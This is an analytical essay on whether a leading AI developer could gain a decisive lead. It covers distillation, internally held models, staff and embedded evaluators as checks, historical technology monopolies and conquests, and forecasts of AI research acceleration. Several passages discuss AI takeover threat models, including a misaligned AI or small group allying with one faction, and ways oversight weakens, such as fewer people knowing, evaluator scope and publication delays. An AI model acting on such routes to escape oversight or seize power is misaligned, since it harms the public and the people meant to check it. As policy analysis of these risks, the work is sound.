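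A leader can also defend against copying without withdrawing its products. Google stopped showing users the full reasoning of its Gemini models, probably because it feared distillation. The US agencies suggest that providers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, without telling them. The Next Web objects that customers who are wrongly suspected would get worse answers and never know why. Lambert thinks it is almost impossible to block distillation completely as long as companies sell access to their best models through programming interfaces.

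### Two proofs of the same result

OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, which copying cannot easily explain. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables, is satisfied. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that every method needs at least about 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c greater than zero. Both companies found methods for which the exponent in the number of steps grows more slowly than n, so no such c exists.

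Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the method on October 16 with no human input. OpenAI announced its own proof on October 26, and Anthropic published the next day. Anthropic describes the two discoveries as independent. Each company also released a version of its proof that a computer can check.

The hypothesis had stood for 27 years, so two refutations published a day apart suggest that the companies' internal models were about equally good at this kind of work. But this is only one problem, and on October 6 OpenAI had released more than 700 manuscripts on 372 open problems, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026). When companies solve this many problems, they will sometimes solve the same one at about the same time, even if one company is well ahead.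 A better test would compare how many of the 372 each company's model could solve.

The discovery also took little computation. Claude produced 14 million tokens, equivalent to about 58 working days of one person's thinking at the rate Epoch AI assumes. OpenAI's agents used roughly 9,000 times as many on the Navier–Stokes problem. A rival with a comparable model and few chips could therefore have made the same discovery.

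Independence is harder to establish when news of a project spreads before publication. Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had unpublished work on closely related fluid equations, and Buckmaster thinks word of it had reached OpenAI before its Navier–Stokes run. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's proof used a method similar to theirs. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied that their work had influenced it. Even a rumour that a problem has been solved could help a competitor choose what its agents work on, much as the o1 announcement helped DeepSeek.

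Researchers outside the two companies quickly found their own proofs of the result. By October 28 Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page elementary proof. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) quotes the pair as saying that the main ideas were their own but that ChatGPT had been "invaluable" in exploring definitions and approaches.

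All of them already knew that the hypothesis was false and could read at least one proof, but they had no access to the models that made the discovery. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), written five days before OpenAI's announcement, Fortnow says that Claude explains proofs better than OpenAI's unreleased model does, though it may be worse at finding them. A theorist outside the companies could therefore use public AI to understand and simplify the published work, but would still have to wait for OpenAI or Anthropic to produce the next discovery.

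Two developers at parity might keep each other from dominating, but that gives everyone else little power over either of them. OpenAI chose what to share and when, though it did want help from the wider community. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as raw research data and explains that OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups to study them.

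Publishing this result also gave away no practical advantage. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best theoretical speed does nothing cleverer than try every combination until a problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. A developer that found a practical way to break common encryption would have a much stronger reason to keep it secret, and even ten days of sole use could be valuable.

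### Models kept inside

Developers also keep some models to themselves, and outsiders usually find out only when a company publishes what the model did. Willison reported on August 1, 2026 that OpenAI had used "an internal version of Astra" on ten mathematical problems on which there had been no real progress for at least a decade. OpenAI put the cost at less than $2,000 per problem. By September 1, it was starting its Navier–Stokes project with an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web. OpenAI had described Astra as its next major model only about a month earlier.

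It is hard to establish how long developers keep such models internal. Some of the manuscripts OpenAI released in October are dated September 23, and Fortnow still called the model behind them unreleased on October 21, so OpenAI was using it for at least four weeks before any release. If the same model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the period was at least seven weeks. OpenAI had presumably also tested the model before giving it famous problems, which would make the period longer.

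Seven weeks may be a substantial lead. At the recent pace of about 27 points a year on Epoch AI's index, that is nearly four points, not much less than the five-point lead Claude Fable 5.2 took in November. But Anthropic also holds back models. Besides the Claude model that found the 3-SAT method, it used an unreleased research version to improve a mathematical bound related to the Riemann hypothesis. That model first tried 650 ideas that failed, then coordinated about 60 copies for a day and a half. When both leading companies hold back their best models, they gain on everyone else but not necessarily on each other.

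Some developers release models to selected partners before the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic also used the model, spending $100,000 on tokens to look for weaknesses in cryptography.

The release of Mythos Preview is also a rough test of whether followers need access to the best model. Z.AI would have found it hard to distil Mythos Preview, yet its GLM-5.3 had comparable hacking abilities about five months later. But Z.AI could have learned from the slightly weaker models still on sale, and the US agencies accuse it of taking billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of the year. Withholding only the top model therefore seems to delay followers by months at best. Nobody knows how much longer a lead would last if a developer also stopped selling its second-best models, because no leading company has tried it.

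### Whether staff and outsiders can hold a developer back

Rivals and the public cannot respond to a model they don't know about, so their response depends largely on the people who do know. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. If all of them worked at frontier developers, about one in nine of those companies' employees signed.

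That is a large share for a public appeal that could annoy an employer. But the signatories addressed the government, which suggests they doubted that staff could slow a company down by themselves. A developer that slowed down alone would also risk being overtaken by a competitor, which its employees could do little to prevent.

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026) reports that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

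Coxon's resignation drew a great deal of public attention to the risks, but any effect on the pace of development is harder to find, since both companies released stronger models in November. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026). If many left, the companies would lose skilled people, but they would also lose the employees most likely to object to a dangerous order or report it.

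Outside evaluators could replace some of that knowledge. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

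OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisation to delay publication.

These arrangements address the problem that outsiders see only released models. An evaluator who works beside the staff might learn of a much stronger internal model, or notice that a company had stopped sharing one with its own safety team. But unlike bank examiners, whose regulator can order a bank to change what it does, the evaluators can only inform others. A delay of a few weeks would matter little for a report on ordinary product safety, but could use up much of the time available to respond to a lead of a few months. A plot could also fall outside the agreed scope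 of the evaluators' work.

The companies let the evaluators in voluntarily and could presumably remove them, but removing them would be conspicuous, which is a real problem for an executive whose plan depends on secrecy.

Automating research weakens the check that staff provide, because fewer people need to know what a company is doing. Suppose each person who knows about a dangerous project has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it is about 95% if 300 people know, but less than 10% if only ten do. The people a chief executive picks for such a project would probably also be the least likely to report it.

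Parts of AI companies' research already need very few people. A Claude model found the 3-SAT method without human input. OpenAI's staff directed the Navier–Stokes run, but agents did most of the work. Employees also have less leverage when they threaten to quit if AI can do their jobs.

Evaluators would face the same problem of scale. To read every message the agents sent during that run, six evaluators would have had to read 450,000 each, so they would need AI to do most of the reading. If the strongest model available to them were the company's own, they would be relying on the system they were supposed to check.

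## Historical cases of technological leads

Governments tried to keep valuable technology to themselves long before AI, and some conquered people who lacked it. Some writers on AI takeover conclude from these cases that a large enough lead allows conquest, while others conclude that leads usually erode first. To support the second conclusion, a case must show that the secret got out before its owner could have used it to win. A leak after twenty years would be too late if the owner needed only two.

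### Britain's export bans

In 1718 Britain made it illegal to recruit its craftsmen for work abroad. As machines began to transform British industry, Parliament also banned the export of textile machinery, and in the 1780s it added equipment for working metal and making paper, glass, pottery and leather. Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, used the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated much of the enforcement. The officials showed great ingenuity, but the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce.

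Emigrants who knew how the machines worked took British textile technology abroad. Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in a Derbyshire cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789. By the end of 1790 he was spinning cotton in Rhode Island on machines he had helped rebuild from memory. Macmillan's *A History of Western Society* describes how William Cockerill, a Lancashire carpenter, began building spinning machines in French-occupied Belgium in 1799. His son John founded a large industrial business in Liège in 1817.

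Some emigrants also took their tools. In a letter of January 1817 that Jeremy quotes, the cutler Samuel Mearbeck recalled that customs officers in Boston had asked whether he swore a false oath to leave England. He answered with a joke about oaths from an old satirical poem, and the officers laughed and wrote it down.

In May 1824 a British parliamentary committee concluded that it was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to keep determined craftsmen in the country, under the existing laws or any new one. According to its resolutions, printed in the parliamentary record, Hansard, the ban on emigration had also backfired. Some craftsmen abroad wanted to come home but stayed away because they wrongly thought that leaving had been a crime. Parliament lifted the ban that year.

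Britain's ban on exporting machinery lasted until 1843, but it may have sped up the loss of skilled workers. Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery* records an MP's complaint in 1826 that the country's best machine builders were leaving every day to make abroad the machines British firms could not sell there. One group of manufacturers had received orders worth £20,000 that it could not fill.

Britain pulled ahead anyway. The table gives percentage shares of world manufacturing from Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*.

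| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| South Asia | 24.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

Britain's share of world manufacturing rose twelvefold between 1750 and 1880. Forethought uses the smaller, eightfold rise in Britain's share of total world output. The two differ partly because Britain specialised in manufacturing and imported much of its food. Britain's manufacturing share was still rising decades after the last ban on exporting machinery ended, so its lead did not depend on keeping its machines at home. But even at Britain's height, other countries made more than three quarters of the world's manufactured goods, and the United States overtook it within twenty years.

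Slater's machines were running about 21 years after Richard Arkwright patented the water-powered spinning frame they copied. That was quick for the eighteenth century, but a war of conquest can take far less time. Britain used its industrial lead against countries that were much further behind. In the First Opium War of 1839–42, steam-powered gunboats helped it force China to open its ports and give up Hong Kong. Britain did not conquer France or Germany, which were never far enough behind. India is a less clear example because the East India Company won control of Bengal in the 1750s and 1760s, before the new factories could have made much difference.

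Clark (2006), in *What made Britannia great?*, also casts some doubt on how much of Britain's power came from its inventions. He compared real wages in England, Ireland and the Netherlands and concluded that most of the new technology benefited Britain's competitors as much as Britain. He attributes Britain's growing industrial and military strength between 1740 and 1850 to unusually fast population growth. England's population roughly tripled in that time, while France's grew by about half.

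Wages are an imperfect guide to military power, since cheap British cloth could raise living standards abroad without making other countries stronger militarily. But if Clark is even partly right, the British case is more worrying for AI than it first appears. Britain needed a century to triple its workforce, whereas a developer with enough chips can triple its number of running AI copies in an afternoon. The spread of British methods did not cancel Britain's advantage in numbers, and a rival with an equally good model but few chips would likewise be outnumbered.

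### Warships and atomic bombs

Weapons are a more direct test, because a lead in weapons can be decisive without any economic growth. Kokotajlo supports his comparison between countries 30 years apart in technology by pointing out that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. He suggests that a single iron-hulled steamship could have defeated all the older ships together.

No navy had ironclads or dreadnoughts to itself for long. France launched the first ocean-going ironclad, *Gloire*, in November 1859, and Britain launched the larger *Warrior* 13 months later. Britain brought *Dreadnought* into service in December 1906, and Germany had a comparable battleship less than three years later. Rivals could see a new ship as soon as it sailed, and the leader needed years to build enough of them to win a war. An AI developer, by contrast, can hide a model and run many copies of it as soon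 as training ends.

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted just over four years, from the first test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. Soviet spies had been inside the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. One of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on a detailed description of the design that the first Soviet bomb copied. Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Spying could not save more because the hardest part was getting the nuclear material. Soviet engineers still had to find enough uranium and build a reactor to turn some of it into plutonium, and their first production reactor started up only in 1948.

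This resembles the position of a government that steals a model's weights but has too few chips to run many copies. But a country that already had the chips could use a stolen model at once, so the four-year delay is a poor guide to how soon stolen weights would matter.

The United States did not use its monopoly on atomic bombs to dominate the world, in large part because it had so few. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, it had two at the end of 1945, nine in July 1946, 13 in July 1947 and 50 in July 1948. The bombs were stored in pieces, and a team of 39 people needed more than two days to assemble one. Only about 30 bombers could carry them.

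The Soviet Union had lost around 27 million people in the Second World War and kept fighting, so 13 bombs would probably not have made it surrender. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities. It expected up to 2.7 million deaths and a loss of 30–40% of Soviet industrial capacity, but did not think this alone would bring surrender. The Red Army could still have overrun much of Western Europe, where the United States had few troops after sending most of its soldiers home.

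Historians also give political and moral reasons. Americans were tired of war, and in 1948 President Truman told advisers that the bomb was not an ordinary military weapon because it killed women, children and unarmed people. The government first tried to negotiate. In 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected the proposal. American leaders also thought they had more time. Shortly before the Soviet test, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb.

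The American nuclear monopoly did not even stop smaller challenges. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, and the United States responded by flying in food and coal.

The American nuclear monopoly ended in 1949 despite extreme secrecy, which supports the view that leads erode. But its short duration does not explain why there was no conquest. Four years would have been enough if the United States had started with several hundred bombs and a government willing to use them. The American stockpile was growing fast by 1949, so the monopoly ended just as it was becoming more useful.

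The limits on the United States might not apply to a leader in AI. The leader's chips could run huge numbers of copies of its AI from the first day, although any weapons the copies designed would still take time to build. Truman's reluctance mattered because he controlled the bomb, but a misaligned AI or a would-be dictator might have no such reluctance. A company could also make the opposite mistake to the CIA's and overestimate how close its rivals were, and so might feel pressed to act before it lost its lead.

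### Small forces that won

The conquests of the early sixteenth century are the usual examples of a small group defeating a much larger one. Kokotajlo collected three of them in a 2020 essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. He argues that a modest advantage in technology and experience can be enough for an AI to take over, in response to people who thought it would need more power than the rest of the world combined.

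Hernán Cortés attacked the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spanish troops, 16 cannon and 13 boats. He also had 80,000 to 200,000 local allies, so the Spaniards were at most about 1% of his army. The Aztecs had 80,000 to 300,000 warriors. Many of the allies came from Tlaxcala, a city that had been considering a revolt before Cortés arrived. After the victory, the Spaniards broke their treaties and took control of their allies too.

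Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during an epidemic and a civil war. He invited the emperor, Atahualpa, to a meeting and captured him in a surprise attack. Afonso de Albuquerque's Portuguese fleet seized important ports around the Indian Ocean, including Malacca in 1511, where little more than a thousand men took a city with far more defenders.

The main objection in online discussion of the essay is that disease was the main cause of the European conquests in the Americas. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did and killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir, which set off the civil war. By some estimates, Old World diseases eventually killed 90% or more of the people of the Americas. Critics also point to Africa, where Europeans conquered most of the interior only in the late nineteenth century. People there had more immunity to European diseases,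 and malaria killed the Europeans until they had quinine.

Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Albuquerque. He argued that even if disease had cut the Aztecs' and Incas' strength by 90%, they would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. The Spaniards' advantage would then have let them beat an enemy 1,000 times their size, rather than 10,000 times. He also thought Africa supported his case, because if malaria kept the Europeans out, their weapons and experience had not failed there.

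The critic who raised the objection thought that a society that loses 90% of its people loses much more than 90% of its power, because armies fall apart and nobody tends the fields. That seems right, but it doesn't fit the timing in Mexico well, because Tenochtitlán fell after a single smallpox epidemic and two of the worst epidemics came later, in 1545 and 1576. Smallpox helped Cortés greatly, but he still faced a large army in 1521, and the troops who matched or outnumbered it were mostly his allies.

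A more basic problem is that Kokotajlo picked three successes. Albuquerque also attacked Calicut in 1510 and Aden in 1513, and failed both times. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men and the same kinds of weapons as Cortés, and only four of the men survived. We would need to count such failures to know how often a small force with better technology wins. Kokotajlo warned that he was not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he had since read some history books and had not changed his mind.

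The conquests show that estimates based on soldiers or economic output can badly understate a small attacker's chances. They also suggest how such an attacker wins. Cortés joined an existing conflict and was useful to one side, and Pizarro captured the one person whose orders everyone followed. An AI or a small company could similarly begin by helping one political faction against another. It would not need an overwhelming lead to do this, but people in that faction would have to believe they were using it for their own ends.

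The Spaniards' technological lead over the Incas lasted long enough for them to take the capital and win more local allies. When the Incas rebelled in 1536, four years into the conquest, some of them had learned to use captured horses and Spanish weapons, but Spain held on to most of the empire.

### How fast technologies usually spread

Economists have measured diffusion across many technologies, which avoids relying on a few famous cases. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, and that newer technologies spread faster. The paper infers adoption dates from the shape of the later usage curve, because good records of first use often do not exist.

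*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, applies a similar method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and finds an average lag of 41 years. The table gives some of the results, including how long the fastest tenth of countries took to adopt each technology.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years | Fastest tenth adopted within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 117 | 35 years |
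| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 | 32 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 19 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 12 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 11 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 1 year |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 7 | 2 years |

A takeover depends on how soon the nearest rival can make the technology itself, whereas these lags measure the time from invention to use in an average country. The last column comes closer, but it still measures use. A rival can have a technology long before its economy counts as having adopted it. By 1799, only 20 years after the date in the table, Cockerill was building spinning machines in Belgium. Conversely, a country can have 3G networks everywhere and buy all the equipment from abroad, just as a company can use an American AI model every day without being able to train one.

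The sample also favours technologies that spread, because Fink and colleagues chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries use widely. That criterion would exclude nuclear weapons, which only nine countries have after eighty years, and the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only ASML sells. Averages from such data can show that widely useful technologies now spread much faster than they used to, but not how long a determined government could keep a dangerous one to itself.

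For AI, the measured catch-up times of months are therefore better evidence than either average. They also seem to fit the historical trend, since the fastest countries adopted the internet within about a year.

### Inventing a technology and using it widely

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that inventing a technology first matters less than using it throughout the economy. His argument covers general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which can improve nearly every industry. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) summarise and review his cases in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*.

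In Ding's account, Britain did well in the first Industrial Revolution because it had many mechanics and engineers who could put machines to use across many industries. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and standardised manufacturing. In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics and seemed likely to overtake the United States, but computers spread more widely through the American economy, and productivity there surged in the 1990s. Japan is the most useful case because, if leading the newest industries were what mattered most, it should have overtaken the United States.

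Ding told the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025) that he found diffusion to be much more central in the work of historians of technology and economic historians than leadership in single industries such as British cotton or German chemicals. Reviewer Daniel Drezner objects that Ding's theory helps only in hindsight, since nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will prove to be general-purpose. Reviewers Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen point out that not every country that adopts technology widely goes on to dominate others, and that governments sometimes block diffusion deliberately.

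If Ding is right, a leading country that hoards its AI gives up much of the national power it could gain from the technology. To use AI throughout its economy, it has to give millions of people and businesses access, and rivals can learn from what they see. This is somewhat reassuring about the risk of one country outgrowing the others, but less so about the risk of a coup or a cyberattack, for which a small group needs only its own copies of the AI.

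Ding's process is also slow. A general-purpose technology typically takes decades to raise productivity, largely because a country has to train people who know how to apply it. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is a special case, because it replaces workers and its "self-replication" could drive its spread. Unlike earlier technologies such as the steam engine, an AI model could help firms adopt it by planning the changes, writing the software and training the staff, in every firm at once.

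Factories, power lines and laws would still take time to change, so wide adoption might take years. But it would be faster than the adoption of electricity, and the country with the most chips could have the most AI copies working as engineers.

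## Forecasts, surveys and the value of a few months' lead

A country four months ahead in steam engines would have gained almost nothing, because steam took decades to change an economy. A four-month lead in AI could be worth much more if AI research itself speeds up.

If AI makes research ten times faster, a rival four months behind the leader speeds up only when its own AI reaches the same level. It still trails by four months, but four months of research now produces as much progress as forty did before.

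The gap is smaller if the follower doesn't have to build that AI itself. Once the leader sells its AI, or somebody steals it, the follower can use it for research too. The table gives the resulting gap, in months of ordinary progress, when the leader starts four months ahead.

| Pace of research after the speed-up | Follower builds its own AI | Follower gets the leader's AI after one month | Follower gets the leader's AI at once |
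|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 times | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 times | 40 | 13 | 4 |
| 30 times | 120 | 33 | 4 |

The gap grows in the third column, but the follower is now also moving fast. At ten times the ordinary pace, it covers 13 months of progress in about 40 days, and at thirty times, it covers 33 months in about 33 days. The faster research gets, the closer the lag comes to one month, which is how long the leader kept its AI private. OpenAI kept its mathematics model in-house for at least four weeks in the autumn of 2026, and perhaps seven or more. A rival with few chips would gain less than the table suggests.

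Kokotajlo's rough standard is that a takeover needs a lead worth 30 years of progress at the ordinary pace. A four-month lead would be enough only if progress were about 90 times faster than that, and he meant progress in technology generally, not just in AI research.

### How fast research is going now

METR's staff spent several months investigating how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast over the year to October 2026 as over the year before, though they would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. When progress is twice as fast as usual, a developer with a four-month lead is ahead by what would usually be eight months of progress.

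Readers have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks its rivals could learn a lot from how it works.

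Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted parts, thinks a doubling is more significant than it sounds. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a model's capability depends on both training compute and software efficiency. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, software has to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Software progress depends on researchers' work and on experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times. The easy ideas also run out sooner, so Cotra estimates that a speed-up of about ten times is needed today, while Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of twelve times.

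The match is encouraging, but it depends on the equal weights. The Google researcher's guess about the value of compute implies a weight of only about 0.3 for researchers' work. With that weight, improving software two to three times as fast would require 10 to 39 times as much of that work. Cotra also points out that if the acceleration leads to further acceleration, simple extrapolation predicts superintelligence within a year.

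The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist has a less dramatic explanation. In a comment on METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread begun two years earlier, the blogger argues that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by a similar factor in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so METR may have measured Anthropic's late adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning. Epoch AI similarly found that progress on three of its four measures of capability sped up around the time reasoning models appeared.

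If this is right, OpenAI had a faster way of improving its models for about a year, led for a while, and then lost the lead to Anthropic. That would be a good example of a one-time speed-up that did not give the first company a lasting advantage. METR's view that AI now causes most of the acceleration counts against this interpretation, but the reasons for that view are redacted.

### What OpenAI's loss data measure

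Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then use reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published this loss for OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing it gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

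METR then fitted two straight lines to the data, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%. Other ways of fitting the trend give speed-ups of four to ten times, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), an AI-written Swedish news report.

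This doesn't mean that AI research is going seven times faster. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time, mostly through later stages of training. The slow early trend in loss therefore makes the recent one look more dramatic.

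Capability gains that loss doesn't capture are hard to measure for closed models. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates them for open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same loss, capability rose about half as fast over time as it did for the best open-weight models (interval 35% to 75%).

According to Techkoll, METR found no matching break in two capability indices. But the top score on Epoch AI's index has risen about twice as fast since April 2026 as in the eight months before. That is much closer to METR's estimate for Anthropic than to a sevenfold acceleration.

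The break may also have an ordinary explanation. The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then benefited from two years of human research at once. If so, the curve is steep because OpenAI is catching up, and it will flatten. Mowshowitz also mentions that the sample of code was small and that the data may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens, though he doubts that the acceleration is just a measurement error.

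### Forecasts that moved by years

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts five days after METR published its report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a company would prefer AI researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They all now think this "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

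The forecasters take METR's report to mean that AI already speeds up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. In August, even with their most aggressive model, they had estimated less than a 4% chance of this by November. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
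| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if software progress feeds on itself | Some time in 2027 |
| The project's full model, adjusted to fit the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

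A speed-up of 1.7 makes a four-month lead worth only about seven months. The next year matters more, because a company that can do without human researchers can accelerate further and will have few employees left who might leak its methods or refuse to help with a coup. But if this happens in 2027, several developers will probably be within weeks or months of each other. Lifland and colleagues also expect that China could steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. They think companies are not on track to align such an AI with human intentions, so the AI itself might take over.

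Sentinel, a forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026). The earlier date would leave about three fewer years for followers to buy chips and for governments to set up checks on the leader. We can't infer from it how far ahead the leader would be.

Ege Erdil, who helped devise the formula for the value of running more copies, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. These estimates put the chance that a leader takes over through such an explosion before 2029 at no more than about 20%. It should be well below that, because the leader would also have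 to stay ahead and choose to use its advantage.

A slow path gives followers and governments more time, but it isn't safe either. If the biggest developers keep adding chips faster than everyone else, they could own or rent most of the world's AI computing power long before 2040.

The agreement among forecasters who expect fast progress is weaker evidence than it looks. Cotra and the AI Futures Project both rely on the METR report, including conclusions whose evidence they cannot see. Cotra thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on the essay and worked on METR's analysis of OpenAI's loss. If METR has overestimated Anthropic's pace, most of these forecasts are wrong in the same direction.

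These forecasts have also moved a lot in one year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) barely changed the group's dates. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, then gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, everyone in the group expected one in 2027.

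Assessments of their *AI 2027* scenario have also shifted over the year. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. By November they thought that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The two comparisons cover different things, so they don't contradict each other. The group deserves credit for revising its forecasts often, but if one report can move the dates this far, another could move them back.

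### What 272 experts thought

Surveys of experts depend less on any one group's model. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025, before most of the recent acceleration. They ran three rounds of the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew well, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

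Power centralisation came fourth, with an average of 3.47. The three risks above it (dangerous capabilities, competition between developers or states, and weapons and cyberattacks) all scored 3.49, so the order among the four means little. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% picked power centralisation, behind only weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

On average, the experts gave power centralisation an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before, with a 95% interval from 12% to 25%. With practical, cost-effective countermeasures, their estimate fell to 11%. Their estimate for competition between developers or states fell from 17% to 7%. The experts seem to think it is easier to reduce competition than to reverse a concentration of power.

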